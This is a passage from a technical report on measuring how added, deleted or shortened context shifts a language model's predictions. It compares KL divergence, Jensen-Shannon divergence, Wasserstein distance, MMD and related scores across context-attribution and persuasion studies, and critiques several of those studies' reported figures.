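Filling in a mask therefore adds a word and removes a possible distraction. A JSD of 0.310 nats between the steps before and after "capital" appears could include both effects. One way to estimate the second effect is to measure the JSD between two runs with the same visible words but different numbers of trailing masks. If that JSD is also close to 0.310, the original shift is weak evidence that the prediction depended on "capital".

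## Removing parts of the context: KL divergence and JSD

Researchers can also delete text instead of replacing it. Deletion suits questions about longer stretches of text, such as how far back a prediction depends on earlier words, or which sentence of a document an answer came from. It adds no masks or random words to the input, but the remaining text can read oddly if it refers to something that was deleted.

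### Shortening the context

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, cut off the beginning of a text and let the model predict the next token from only the last c tokens. The reference run uses up to 1,023 tokens. For every c they compute

D(c) = KL(p_full‖p_c)

where p_full is the prediction with the full context and p_c is the prediction with the last c tokens. D(c) measures how much information the model loses by seeing only those tokens. It generally falls as the context grows, and they credit each fall to the token that has just entered the context:

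Δ(c) = D(c − 1) − D(c)

If D is 1.2 nats with the last 20 tokens and 0.7 nats with the last 21, the token 21 places back gets a score of 0.5 nats. A score can be negative, since an extra token sometimes moves the prediction further from the full-context prediction.

They preferred KL to the loss on the true next token because a text usually has many plausible continuations. In one example, from a Harry Potter novel, an owl swoops through a window, and some sentences later a man explains that his wife is "mortally afraid of birds". The model's prediction for the word after "afraid of" changes sharply when words such as "owl" and "swooped" enter the context. KL measures the effect of those words on the whole prediction, including rival continuations such as "spiders".

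Developers usually train language models on chunks that start at arbitrary points in a document, so a text cut to begin mid-sentence is generally not out-of-distribution.

Cífka and Liutkus tested two versions of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J on eight English documents with 20,672 tokens in total. Most of the improvement in prediction loss came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens, and the importance scores shrank roughly in inverse proportion to distance. Predictions of proper nouns depended more on distant text. GPT-J predicted them worse than any other kind of word when the context was short, but better than ordinary nouns when it had more than about 160 tokens. Eight documents are a small sample, but *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in much longer texts. For 75% to 80% of sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were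 enough to reproduce an accurate full-context prediction.

A high score means that a token adds something to the text that comes after it, not that the token is important by itself. The method also can't remove a sentence from the middle of a document while keeping the earlier sentences, which a researcher needs to do to find the source of an answer.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Li and colleagues developed a method for this called ARC-JSD. It is meant for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. The method works as follows:

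1. The model answers the question with all the retrieved sentences in its input.
2. The researcher deletes one sentence and runs the model on the remaining context, the question and the same answer.
3. At each token of the answer, the researcher computes the JSD between the predictions with and without the sentence, then adds up the values.
4. After repeating this for every sentence, the researcher ranks the sentences by their totals.

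In symbols, the score of sentence i is

score(i) = Σⱼ JSD( pⱼ , pⱼ⁻ⁱ )

where pⱼ is the prediction of the answer's j-th token with the full context and pⱼ⁻ⁱ is the prediction without sentence i.

The answer has to stay the same so that both runs predict the same positions, but this also lets the model use earlier tokens of the answer to predict later ones. In one example the answer is "Boise, Idaho", and a model that has seen "Boise" can predict "Idaho" without any document. Most of the JSD therefore falls on the tokens where the answer first states something new.

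The score reflects which parts of the context an answer drew on, even if the answer misused them. Li and colleagues asked a model why pregnant women should not take ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug. The answer gave the right reason but also presented two general side effects as dangers specific to pregnancy. The context sentence with the right reason scored 20.31, and the one about side effects scored 16.71. A reader could use the second score to find the source of the mistake.

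#### Accuracy and cost

Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. They took questions from three datasets: TyDi QA, which has short contexts, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The main baseline was ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024. It deletes many random combinations of sentences, records the probability of the answer each time, and fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight. The accuracies below are averages over the four models.

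| Dataset | Sentences per context | Runs, ContextCite | Runs, ARC-JSD | Accuracy, ContextCite | Accuracy, ARC-JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 4.8 | 256 | about 6 | 74.9% | 80.6% |
| HotpotQA | 51.1 | 256 | about 52 | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| MuSiQue | 93.6 | 256 | about 95 | 56.9% | 70.2% |

ARC-JSD was more accurate in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 4.9 to 17.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 10.7%, but the average calculated from their published accuracies is 10.6 percentage points.

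ARC-JSD is reportedly up to three times as fast as ContextCite, a smaller speedup than the number of runs would suggest, especially for TyDi QA. Running ContextCite 256 times is also wasteful on that dataset, because a context of five sentences has only 32 possible combinations of deleted sentences. ARC-JSD needs one run for every sentence, so its advantage shrinks as documents get longer. Beyond 255 sentences, it would need more runs than ContextCite's 256.

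The gain in accuracy doesn't show that JSD is a better measure than probability, because the two methods also differ in which sentences they delete together and in whether they fit a linear model. To isolate the effect of the measure, a researcher has to keep the deletions the same and change only the formula, as Li and colleagues do in an appendix.

#### Scores that are too large

Some of the printed scores can't be sums of JSDs. In one example, a model was asked who founded the Burntisland Shipbuilding Company and answered "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre." The sentence that names the founders scored 41.86, and the next sentence scored 0.12. The JSD at one token is at most 1 bit, so a total of 41.86 would need at least 42 tokens if the unit is the bit, or 61 if it is the nat, and a four-word answer has far fewer.

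The paper doesn't mention any scaling that would explain the number. If the program multiplies every score by a constant, the ranking of sentences doesn't change. If it computes an unbounded measure such as the Jeffreys divergence, some rankings could differ from JSD's. In the shipbuilding example, the two sentences' scores are so far apart that the same one would almost certainly rank first under either measure. The scores are much closer in another example, where the model has to say where the parent company of Tom Thumb, an American grocery chain, is based. It needs one sentence linking Tom Thumb to Albertsons and another placing Albertsons in Boise, and these scored 6.14 and 6.73.

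### Finding the attention heads involved

Li and colleagues also use JSD to look for the parts of the model that carry information from the source sentence to the answer. They examine attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. They use the logit lens to turn each part's output into a distribution over the vocabulary, as though it were the model's final output. They do this with the full context and then without the top-ranked sentence, and rank the parts by the JSD between the two distributions. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the later layers, and the highest-scoring MLP layers were in the middle and later parts of the model.

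The ranking was tested by masking the ten highest-scoring heads and measuring how far the predictions moved. The average JSD score was 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten heads chosen at random. The selected heads therefore matter more, but random heads produce about two thirds of the effect, with widely varying scores (±0.76). The test also doesn't show that the selected heads deal with the context in particular, because masking a head that the model needs for grammar would move the predictions too.

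As a further check, Li and colleagues compare the JSD ranking of layers with a ranking by "semantic gain", which is how much each layer moves the model's internal representation towards the tokens of the answer. They average the two rankings and report how well each correlates with the average. The printed rank correlations run from 6.65 to 8.06, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The reported significance levels are about right for correlations of 0.67 to 0.81 over ten layers, so the printed values are probably ten times too large.

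Even the smaller correlations are weak evidence that the rankings agree. Each ranking makes up half of the average it is compared with, so two unrelated rankings would each have a correlation of about 0.7 with their average. Directly correlating the JSD ranking with the semantic-gain ranking would have been a better test.

### JSD compared with KL, TV, Wasserstein distance and MMD

In the appendix, Li and colleagues argue that JSD is the best measure for ranking sentences. They object to Wasserstein distance because of the choice of token costs, described earlier, and to the other alternatives for different reasons.

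#### KL divergence

Arguably, the full-context prediction should come first in KL, as it does in Cífka and Liutkus, because KL then measures the information lost through the deletion. This partly answers the objection that KL's two directions can rank sentences differently and that the choice between them is arbitrary.

The objection about rare tokens is stronger. Suppose that deleting one sentence changes the prediction from Paris to Lyon, as in the running example, and that deleting another keeps the top answer but lowers a rival's probability from 0.1 to one in a trillion. If the top answer had the other 0.9, KL is 1.456 nats for the first deletion and 2.44 nats for the second, so it ranks the deletion that only ruled out a rival above the one that changed the answer. JSD reverses the ranking, with 0.310 nats for the first and 0.036 nats for the second. Because the scores add up over an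 answer's tokens, a single token like this could decide the KL ranking.

#### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes account of how similar tokens are, as Wasserstein distance does, but needs no transport plan. The researcher chooses a similarity k(s,t) for every pair of tokens, called a kernel, and computes

MMD² = Σₛ Σₜ (p(s) − q(s)) k(s,t) (p(t) − q(t))

Suppose the similarity is 1 between a token and itself, 0.8 between Paris and Lyon, and 0 between Party and either city. From the ground-truth input to the masked input, Paris loses 0.7 and Lyon gains 0.7. The squares of these two changes add up to 0.98, and subtracting 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.784 for the similarity between the cities gives an MMD² of 0.196. For the random input, MMD² is 0.98, because Party has no similarity to the cities and nothing is subtracted. MMD² is therefore five times as large for the random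 input as for the masked input, the same ratio as between the Wasserstein distances of 0.7 and 0.14.

If every token is similar only to itself, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences in probability, and the two changes are equal again. Only the kernel makes them differ, just as the token costs did, and Li and colleagues object to it for the same reason. They also note that using the full table of similarities takes a lot of computation, and that an approximation with 256 components would still take about 256 times as much as JSD.

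#### The argument against total variation

Li and colleagues argue that TV is a poor measure because it measures how much probability moved but not where. In their invented example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05 with the full context. Deleting one sentence moves 0.05 from the third token to the second, which leaves the top token unchanged. Deleting a different sentence moves 0.05 from the first token to the second, which changes the model's answer. TV is 0.05 in both cases.

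They don't compute the JSD for the same numbers, and it counts against their argument.

| After the deletion | Top token | TV | JSD (nats) | KL from the full context (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.52, 0.48, 0) | Unchanged | 0.05 | 0.0180 | Infinite |
| (0.47, 0.48, 0.05) | Changed | 0.05 | 0.0013 | 0.0053 |

JSD is about 14 times as large for the harmless change as for the one that alters the answer. By Li and colleagues' standard, TV does better here because it at least rates the two changes alike.

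For small changes, JSD is approximately

JSD ≈ ⅛ Σₜ (p(t) − q(t))² / m(t)

where m is the midpoint of p and q. A loss of 0.05 therefore counts for more if the token had little probability to begin with. In the harmless change the third token loses everything it had, whereas in the other change both tokens have about half the probability and neither changes much in proportion.

None of these measures accounts for the top token's margin, so a researcher who wants to know whether a deletion changes the answer should compare the top tokens directly.

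The experimental comparison is better evidence than the example. Li and colleagues replaced JSD with the other measures on HotpotQA and TyDi QA, using all four models, and concluded that JSD gives the best trade-off between accuracy and computation. Part of the disadvantage of Wasserstein distance and MMD is that they need more computation. KL and TV need about as much as JSD, so the conclusion about them depends on accuracy. The results appear only as charts and cover only one way of deleting text and one way of adding up the scores, so they don't establish that JSD is better in general.

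### Low scores and what counts as evidence

A ranking always has a top sentence, even if the answer doesn't depend on the context. One remedy is to count a sentence as evidence only if its score reaches a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.02 bits, the bounds that connect JSD to TV imply that a single token's JSD can reach it only if at least 2% of the probability moves, and always reaches it if at least 17% moves.

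The summed JSD grows with the number of tokens, so many tiny shifts in a long answer can push it above the 0.02-bit threshold. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) averages the JSD over the tokens instead. This allows comparisons between answers of different lengths, but the average can hide a single decisive token. Summing and averaging rank the sentences within one answer identically, because averaging divides every score by the same number of tokens.

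A threshold is also hard to apply to published scores such as 41.86 without knowing how the program scales them.

#### Comparing with the deletion of an irrelevant sentence

Deleting any sentence changes the prediction a little, because it shortens the text and shifts the position of what follows. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, control for this by separately deleting a sentence that annotators marked as supporting the answer and an irrelevant sentence from the same paragraph with the same number of tokens. A measure passes if it is larger when the supporting sentence is deleted, so guessing would pass half the time.

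They focused mainly on pairs where the model's answer stayed the same after both deletions. There the model may be relying on something it learned in training, and checking only the answer would not reveal the lost evidence. They tested four models on 2,414 questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset. In another test, they removed supporting words from the output of LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens prompts, and compared this with removing the same number of other words.

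| Measure | One sentence deleted, answer unchanged | Words removed from shortened prompts, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SELD | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| JSD | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| MMD over the top 100 tokens | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Drop in the answer's log-probability | 53.9% | 75.0% |

The answer's log-probability does as well as JSD when the answer is free to change, but it is nearly useless when the answer stays the same. In that case, JSD still detects some of the changes in the other tokens' probabilities. The result also gives some independent support to Li and colleagues' preference for JSD over MMD, although the MMD method here is an adaptation that uses only the top 100 tokens.

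But JSD still fails in about 30% of the unchanged pairs. In those pairs, deleting the irrelevant sentence changed the prediction more than deleting the supporting one, so no fixed threshold could separate the two. Lei and Liu compute JSD only at the first token of the answer, so ARC-JSD, which uses every token, might do better.

SELD, the measure that did best, is one minus the correlation between the two runs' logits:

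SELD = 1 − corr(z_full, z_edited)

SELD gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, however unlikely. It is also unaffected by a uniform loss of confidence. If the prediction goes from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the logits, after subtracting a constant, shrink by a common factor, so SELD is zero, while JSD is 0.024 nats.

Lei and Liu attribute the gap to JSD mostly reflecting the few most likely tokens. The example above, where JSD reacted most to the least likely token, involved a different kind of change. When two tokens lose the same amount of probability, the rarer one adds more to JSD, but when both are halved, the more likely one adds more. Halving a probability of 0.4 adds a thousand times as much as halving one of 0.0004. SELD kept its advantage when Lei and Liu excluded the 1,000 most likely tokens, so losing evidence apparently causes many proportional changes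 among tokens that the model would almost never produce.

This makes SELD good at detecting that evidence has been removed, but a large value doesn't necessarily mean that the model will write anything different. JSD corresponds more closely to changes a reader would notice in the output.

#### Answers the model already had

A low score can also mean that the model would have given the same answer without the documents. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test for this by changing a fact, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. The model answered from memory if it repeats its original answer, and relied on the passages if it gives the altered fact. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory.

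They then tested how well ten methods distinguished the two kinds of claim without any substitution. They report the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory above a randomly chosen claim from the passages, so random guessing would score 0.5.

- Comparing the predictions with and without the whole context, at the token where the disputed fact appears, gave an average of 0.79. Token-level JSD did about as well as the drop in log-probability.
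- Making the same comparison over a whole sentence gave 0.67 to 0.70.
- Deleting one passage at a time gave 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model.

The difference between the first two results is a reason to look at the divergence at individual tokens before summing or averaging it over an answer. Most tokens in a sentence have nothing to do with the disputed fact and only add noise.

Abbas and colleagues considered even 0.79 too low to recommend acting on the result. They conclude that the comparison measures what information the model had stored, not what information it used. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.8 both with and without a passage that names Paris. The JSD is zero, which suggests that the model answered from memory. But if the model switches to Lyon when someone edits the passage to say Lyon, it was relying on the passage. Deleting the passage can't reveal this,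 because the model's memory contains the same fact and either source is enough to produce the answer.

### Two sentences with the same fact

The same thing happens when the fact appears twice in the context. Suppose two sentences mention that a character's train went to Paris. The model gives Paris a probability of 0.8 if the context contains at least one of them and 0.1 if it contains neither, with the rest divided as in the running example. Deleting either sentence alone doesn't change the prediction, so each has a JSD of zero and ARC-JSD ranks them with the irrelevant sentences. Deleting both gives a JSD of 0.310 nats.

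Other ways of deleting text divide the credit differently. The table shows how much of Paris's probability each method would attribute to each copy.

| Method | Earlier copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one sentence at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Extend the context backwards, as in context length probing | 0 | 0.7 |
| Delete each sentence half the time at random and fit a linear model | 0.35 | 0.35 |

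Context length probing gives all the credit to the later copy because it reaches that copy first. The linear model, a simplified version of ContextCite, splits the credit equally because some of its random deletions remove both copies. The accuracies on HotpotQA and MuSiQue don't reflect this advantage of ContextCite.

When an answer needs two sentences, deleting either one removes the answer. Each sentence therefore gets full credit, which is too much, as with the two sentences about Tom Thumb and Albertsons.

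Repeated facts are common in practice. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studied long documents containing text and images. When a question's answer appeared in more than one place, hiding only the region marked as the correct source often left the answer unchanged. In 41% to 56% of these cases, the region appeared unnecessary in this test even though hiding every copy changed the answer. Retrieval makes this likely because a search tends to return several passages that say the same thing. For half of the questions with a copy on another page, a standard keyword search ranked both pages in its top five.

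Deleting every pair of sentences in turn would catch facts that appear twice, but it takes many model runs. A MuSiQue context with 94 sentences has 4,371 pairs, and catching a fact that appears three times means deleting groups of three, of which there are about 134,000. Grouping sentences that state the same fact and deleting each group as a whole takes fewer runs, but someone has to decide which sentences belong together.

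When no single deletion moves the prediction much, one extra run without any context can at least help show why. If the prediction still barely moves, the model didn't need the context. If it moves a lot, the fact is probably repeated. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity* computes the JSD for both single deletions and deletion of the whole context for each answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a related check, which deletes the top-ranked parts of the context together and measures how much the answer's probability falls. A ranking that misses both copies of a fact does badly on this check because the answer stays probable.

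Some methods try to correct for repetition. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) scores each part of the input by what it adds to the rest, which avoids spreading credit over overlapping passages. This works well for finding information that appears only once, but a fact that appears twice gets little credit in either place because each copy adds nothing to the other. The paper also warns against deleting the question along with the other parts, because the model's output becomes incoherent without it and the question then gets most of the credit. ARC-JSD avoids this problem by deleting only retrieved sentences.

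*Jevidence* (2026) trains a model to predict the results of deleting one part of the context at a time. The trained model agrees with human annotators about the relevant evidence more often than the deletions do. It does better on questions where single deletions fail, which are those with repeated evidence and those the language model can answer without the document. This is probably because it learns what evidence looks like from the cases where deletion works and applies this to the rest. But if the language model answers from memory, a sentence that annotators marked as evidence may have had no influence on the answer. Agreement with annotators therefore shows that a method finds text that supports the answer, but doesn't show that this text produced it.

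## Adding a claim to the context: a Wasserstein score with a target answer

Researchers also add text to a prompt to see whether it changes the model's answer. For example, they might put "The official language of Brazil is French" before a question about Brazil's official language. The model may still answer "Portuguese" but give "French" a much higher probability than before. The reference run uses the question alone, and the changed run uses the claim followed by the question.

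The invented numbers below show why the size of the change isn't enough.

| Prompt | Portuguese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After "The official language of Brazil is French" | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| After "The official language of Brazil is not Portuguese" | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each claim moves 40% of the probability and leaves Portuguese as the most likely answer. For both claims, the KL from the changed run to the reference run is 0.695 nats and the JSD is 0.121 nats. But only the first claim makes the model more likely to answer "French".

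### The KL persuasion score

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure how persuasive a context is by the KL divergence between the two predictions, with the changed run first:

persuasion score = KL(p_with‖p_without)

They also average the score over many contexts to get a question's susceptibility, which measures how easily added text changes the answer. Their formal definition sets p_without to the average prediction over all contexts, which makes susceptibility the mutual information between the context and the answer. Using the prediction for the question alone as p_without makes the result too large by the KL divergence from the average prediction to the question-only prediction.

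Du and colleagues tested the score on 122 types of fact, such as capitals and official languages, with six Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For each type they used 100 entities, half of them real and half invented by GPT-4, and 600 contexts. Contexts that mentioned the entity in the question almost always scored higher than those that didn't. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, questions about real entities were significantly less susceptible than questions about invented ones for 73 of the 122 types, which fits the idea that the model relies on what it learned in training.

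A more direct test is whether contexts that persuade the model score higher than contexts that leave its answer unchanged. They scored significantly higher for 59% of the types with open questions, but for only 34% with yes-no questions. Changing "is" to "is not" in the context significantly changed the score for 74% of the types with open questions and 88% with yes-no questions, raising it for some types and lowering it for others. Neither result shows whether the model moved towards the answer in the context or away from it.

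KL's sensitivity to rare tokens also affects the score. When a claim makes French certain, the score is 3.0 nats if the probability of French was 0.05 beforehand and 13.8 nats if it was one in a million.

### Measuring the distance to a target

Nguyen and colleagues add a direction by choosing a target answer and measuring whether the context brings the prediction closer to it. Their targeted persuasion score (TPS) is

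TPS = W(p_without, target) − W(p_with, target)

A positive score means that the context moved the prediction towards the target, and a negative score means that it moved it away. The target can be any distribution, but it usually puts all its probability on one answer, a. The Wasserstein distance is then just the average cost of reaching that answer, so

TPS = Σₜ (p_without(t) − p_with(t)) c(t,a)

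In the basic version, moving probability to the target costs 1 from any other answer. The distance to the target is therefore 1 − p(a), and the score simplifies to

basic TPS = p_with(a) − p_without(a)

This is the change in the target's probability, which doesn't require optimal transport to calculate. With French as the target, the change is 0.40 for the first claim about Brazil and 0 for the second.

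The equation for this cost appears to have the direction reversed, including in the published conference version. As written, it assigns a cost to moving probability out of the target and none to moving it in, so every score would be zero. The formula above follows the paper's prose and matches its worked example, in which a model initially gives four options equal probability. A context that makes the target certain scores 0.75, and one that makes another option certain scores −0.25. In both cases, KL is 1.386 nats and JSD is 0.380 nats.

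Other researchers use the change in an answer's log-probability, which can also be positive or negative. *LLM Microscope* (2025) measures this change for the correct answer. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it separately for the added sentence and for other possible responses, which distinguishes a model that repeats the context from one whose other answers also shift. Unlike the basic TPS, the change in log-probability can be large for an answer that remains very unlikely, as can the log odds ratio described earlier.

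### Ratings from 0 to 9

The basic score ignores any movement that stops short of the target. The ordinal version counts it by setting the cost between two ratings to their difference divided by 9. Suppose a model is certain that a film deserves a 2, and a review makes it certain of another rating. With 9 as the target, the measures give:

| New rating | KL | JSD | Basic TPS | Ordinal TPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
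| 0 | Infinite | 0.693 nats | 0 | −2/9 |
| 7 | Infinite | 0.693 nats | 0 | 5/9 |
| 9 | Infinite | 0.693 nats | 1 | 7/9 |

When the rating rises from 2 to 7, the distance to the target falls from 7/9 to 2/9, so the ordinal score is 5/9. KL and JSD each have the same value in every row because the old and new predictions never overlap.

With a target at the top of the scale, the ordinal score has a simple meaning. If all the probability is on ratings, the distance to 9 is (9 − average rating)/9, so

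ordinal TPS = (average rating with the context − average rating without it) / 9

The score can therefore miss changes that don't affect the average. If a model moves from a certain 7 to an even split between 5 and 9, the score is zero even though all the probability has moved. The score can also miss changes when the target is in the middle of the scale. If the target is 5, a model that moves from 3 to 7 scores zero because it is no closer to the target. Also reporting the Wasserstein distance between the two runs would reveal both changes. For ratings, that distance is also the largest value the TPS could have in either direction.

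Nguyen and colleagues' cost function assigns zero cost to moving probability between ratings and other tokens, so a context that makes the model refuse to rate the film would raise the score for every target, including 0 and 9.

### Official languages and word senses

Nguyen and colleagues first tested the basic score on 500 questions about official languages. They put a false claim before each question and used the language named in the claim as the target. With Qwen-2.5 7B, scores were generally higher when the model's top answer changed to the target. This is almost guaranteed, since an answer usually has to gain probability to become the top one. Some claims also had high scores without making the target the top answer, which is a more informative result.

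The second test used 100 words with four meanings each. For each meaning, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that used the word in that sense. The model had to pick the right definition both with and without one of these sentences. The average score towards the intended meaning was significantly above zero for all but 31 of the 400 meanings (7.75%).

The score here can be low even if the sentences worked. Without any sentence, the model already gave 93% of its probability to the definition of "run" as moving fast on foot, so the basic score for that meaning couldn't exceed 0.07. Dividing the score by 1 − p_without(a) would give the share of the possible gain that the context achieved.

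The semantic version defines the distance between two meanings as the cosine distance between embeddings of their definitions, so a switch between similar meanings scores less than a switch between dissimilar ones. Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between this distance and the amount by which the basic score exceeds the semantic one. But the formula makes this almost inevitable. If a sentence moves all the probability from one meaning to another at distance c, the basic score is 1 and the semantic score is c, so the difference is 1 − c. The correlation confirms that the calculation works as intended, but not that the embeddings capture meaning well.

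Some of the results suggest that they don't:

- **"Doctor" as the holder of a PhD.** The basic score is 1.000 and the semantic score is 0.012. The sentences persuaded the model completely, but the embeddings treat this definition as almost identical to "a licensed medical practitioner", the meaning it apparently preferred before.
- **"Die".** The basic scores imply that the model initially gave at least 92% of its probability to "cut or shape with a die", assuming it chose one of the four definitions. Moving from there to the definition about the end of physical life has a semantic score of only 0.027, while moving to "stop operating or functioning" scores 0.995. Few people would consider death that close to cutting metal and that far from ceasing to function.
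- **"Dependable" as consistent in performance.** The basic score is 0.864 and the semantic score is −0.017.

The two versions can have opposite signs when the target is close to the original answer and some of the probability moves to a more distant answer. In the report's running example, Lyon is at a distance of 0.2 from Paris and 1 from Party. Suppose the model gives Paris a probability of 1, and adding a context changes the prediction to 0.7 for Lyon and 0.3 for Party. The basic score towards Lyon is 0.7. But the Wasserstein distance from the prediction to Lyon rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so the score that uses these distances is −0.1.

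### Film reviews

The main experiments used the ordinal score on 1,000 films, with reviews written by ChatGPT. Nguyen and colleagues gave the model negative reviews of films it rated above 4.5 on average, with 0 as the target, and positive reviews of films it rated below 4.5, with 9 as the target. With only a few reviews, negative ones scored higher. The gap disappeared as the number of reviews grew towards ten, because the score for positive reviews rose slightly while the score for negative ones hardly changed. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 7B showed the same pattern.

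Nguyen and colleagues infer from this that negative information may be more persuasive. The starting ratings could also explain part of the gap, since the two groups contain different films. A film that starts at 8 can fall by eight points, but one that starts at 3 can rise by only six.

They then compared the score for a group of reviews with the average of the scores each review got on its own. When all the reviews agreed, the two were about equal. When a minority disagreed, the group score fell less than the average did, so the dissenting reviews had less influence in a group than on their own. But the researchers always placed the dissenting reviews in the middle, and their next experiment suggests that this position reduces a review's influence.

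#### Where the dissenting review stands

In that experiment, each film had nine positive reviews and one negative one. The researchers kept the positive reviews in order and put the negative review in each of the ten possible positions. For each film, they looked for positions with unusual scores, meaning scores more than three median absolute deviations from the median of the ten. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the scores from their median.

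In Qwen-2.5 models of four sizes, the ordinal score was significantly lower when the negative review came first or last than when it was in the middle. The effect was most prominent in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters). It was less clear in the basic score, which measures only changes in the probability of a 9, and did not appear at all in the model's top rating. The pattern also appeared in Llama but not in Gemma 7B.

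The number of unusual scores shows how often position mattered, but not how much, because even a tiny difference counts as unusual when most positions have nearly identical scores. The experiment also doesn't show that Wasserstein distance was necessary. Because the ordinal score follows the average rating, a researcher could have found the same effect by calculating that average.

### Political sentences

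Nguyen and colleagues also used the score to check whether detailed instructions bring a model closer to expert judgement. They had Qwen-2.5 7B place sentences from British party manifestos, 3,623 about economic policy and 785 about social policy, on a five-point scale from left to right. The target for each sentence was the experts' average rating, rounded to a whole number.

| Added to the prompt | Mean TPS, social | Mean TPS, economic |
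|---|---|---|
| Technical definitions of left and right | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Five sentences with expert ratings | 0.062 | −0.072 |

The definitions had little effect on average, but the model's ratings of individual sentences moved both towards and away from the expert rating. The five examples made the model's economic ratings worse. An unsigned measure would have counted these harmful shifts as influence, just like the helpful ones. The researchers tried only one random set of examples per topic, so a different set might have helped.

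### Repeating the same claim

*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeating a claim, however many times, does not always persuade a standard type of transformer. The proof relies on idealized assumptions, including an unlimited context window. As the number of repetitions grows, the model's prediction approaches a limit that depends on the question. For some questions the limit favours the claimed answer, and for others the model keeps its original answer.

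Hu and colleagues tested six models with up to 1,000 repetitions. The KL between predictions at different numbers of repetitions levelled off, which shows that the predictions had settled but not which answer was more likely. To measure that, they subtract the original answer's logit from the claimed answer's. A positive difference means that the claimed answer is now more likely than the original.

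They also estimated the limit of this gap from the models' internal activations and used its sign to predict whether the answer would change. The predictions were right 80% to 86% of the time on average, depending on the type of claim and the number of repetitions. But in some tests one outcome was much more common than the other, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. For Falcon3-7B with 500 repetitions of a correct claim, the published scores imply that always predicting the more common outcome would have done about as well.

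### Choosing the costs and the target

The ordinal cost is the easiest to defend because the order of the answers is part of the question. Studies that compare models' answers with people's often choose their measure by whether the answers are ordered. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered ones, while *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) recommends TV for unordered answers. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, uses both Wasserstein distance and JSD but notes that JSD ignores the order of the four urgency levels. For unordered answers, the basic TPS avoids the problems with embeddings, and a researcher who uses the semantic version should report the basic score too.

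The score depends on the target as well as the costs. With French as the target, the two claims about Brazil have basic scores of 0.40 and 0, but with Portuguese as the target, both score −0.40. Reporting the score for both the claimed and the original answer shows whether a claim made its own answer more likely or only made the original less likely.

Both the KL score and the TPS experiments use only the next token, so they can't distinguish two answers that begin with the same token. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) criticizes the KL score for this and proposes a version that compares whole answers. The definition of TPS also allows longer answers, if the researcher can list them and calculate their probabilities.

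#### Movement towards the truth

A positive score towards the claimed answer shows that the claim was persuasive, whether or not it was true. Measuring whether a context helps requires using the correct answer as the target. *Entropic Context Shaping* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of two passages about where the 2021 Super Bowl was played, one correctly naming Tampa and the other wrongly naming Glendale. Both can produce a large KL divergence, but only the Tampa passage makes the correct answer more likely.

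Kim proposes selecting useful passages by the change in the correct answer's log-probability, minus a penalty for length. In a test of finding the relevant turns in a long conversation, the method scored 0.265 out of 1 with Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.020 with Qwen2.5 7B. Simple word matching scored 0.154. These results are weak evidence about whether a signed score is useful, because Kim's discussion of them describes the method as computing KL divergence.

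The size of the shift is a poor substitute for a target answer when nobody knows the correct answer in advance. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the same questions with correct and with false information. The JSD between the predictions with and without the context averaged 0.069 higher for false information. But when the information was false, the JSD was nearly the same whether the model could answer correctly by itself (0.375) or not (0.367). JSD could therefore help detect a conflict, but not determine whether the model's own answer was right.

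They also tested AdaCAD, a method that strengthens the influence of the context in proportion to this JSD. On 267 questions that the model could answer correctly by itself, false information led to a wrong answer 19.9% of the time with ordinary decoding and 69.7% with AdaCAD. Ordinary decoding avoided errors mostly by giving no answer, and both methods were right only 11% to 13% of the time. With correct information, AdaCAD did better than ordinary decoding because it gave more weight to a context that was true.

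## Comparing outputs when only sampled text is available

The measures described so far need the model's probabilities, or at least those of its most likely tokens. Companies that sell API access to a closed model often return only the generated text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 500 models, returned log-probabilities. Those endpoints returned them only for the top 5 to 20 tokens.

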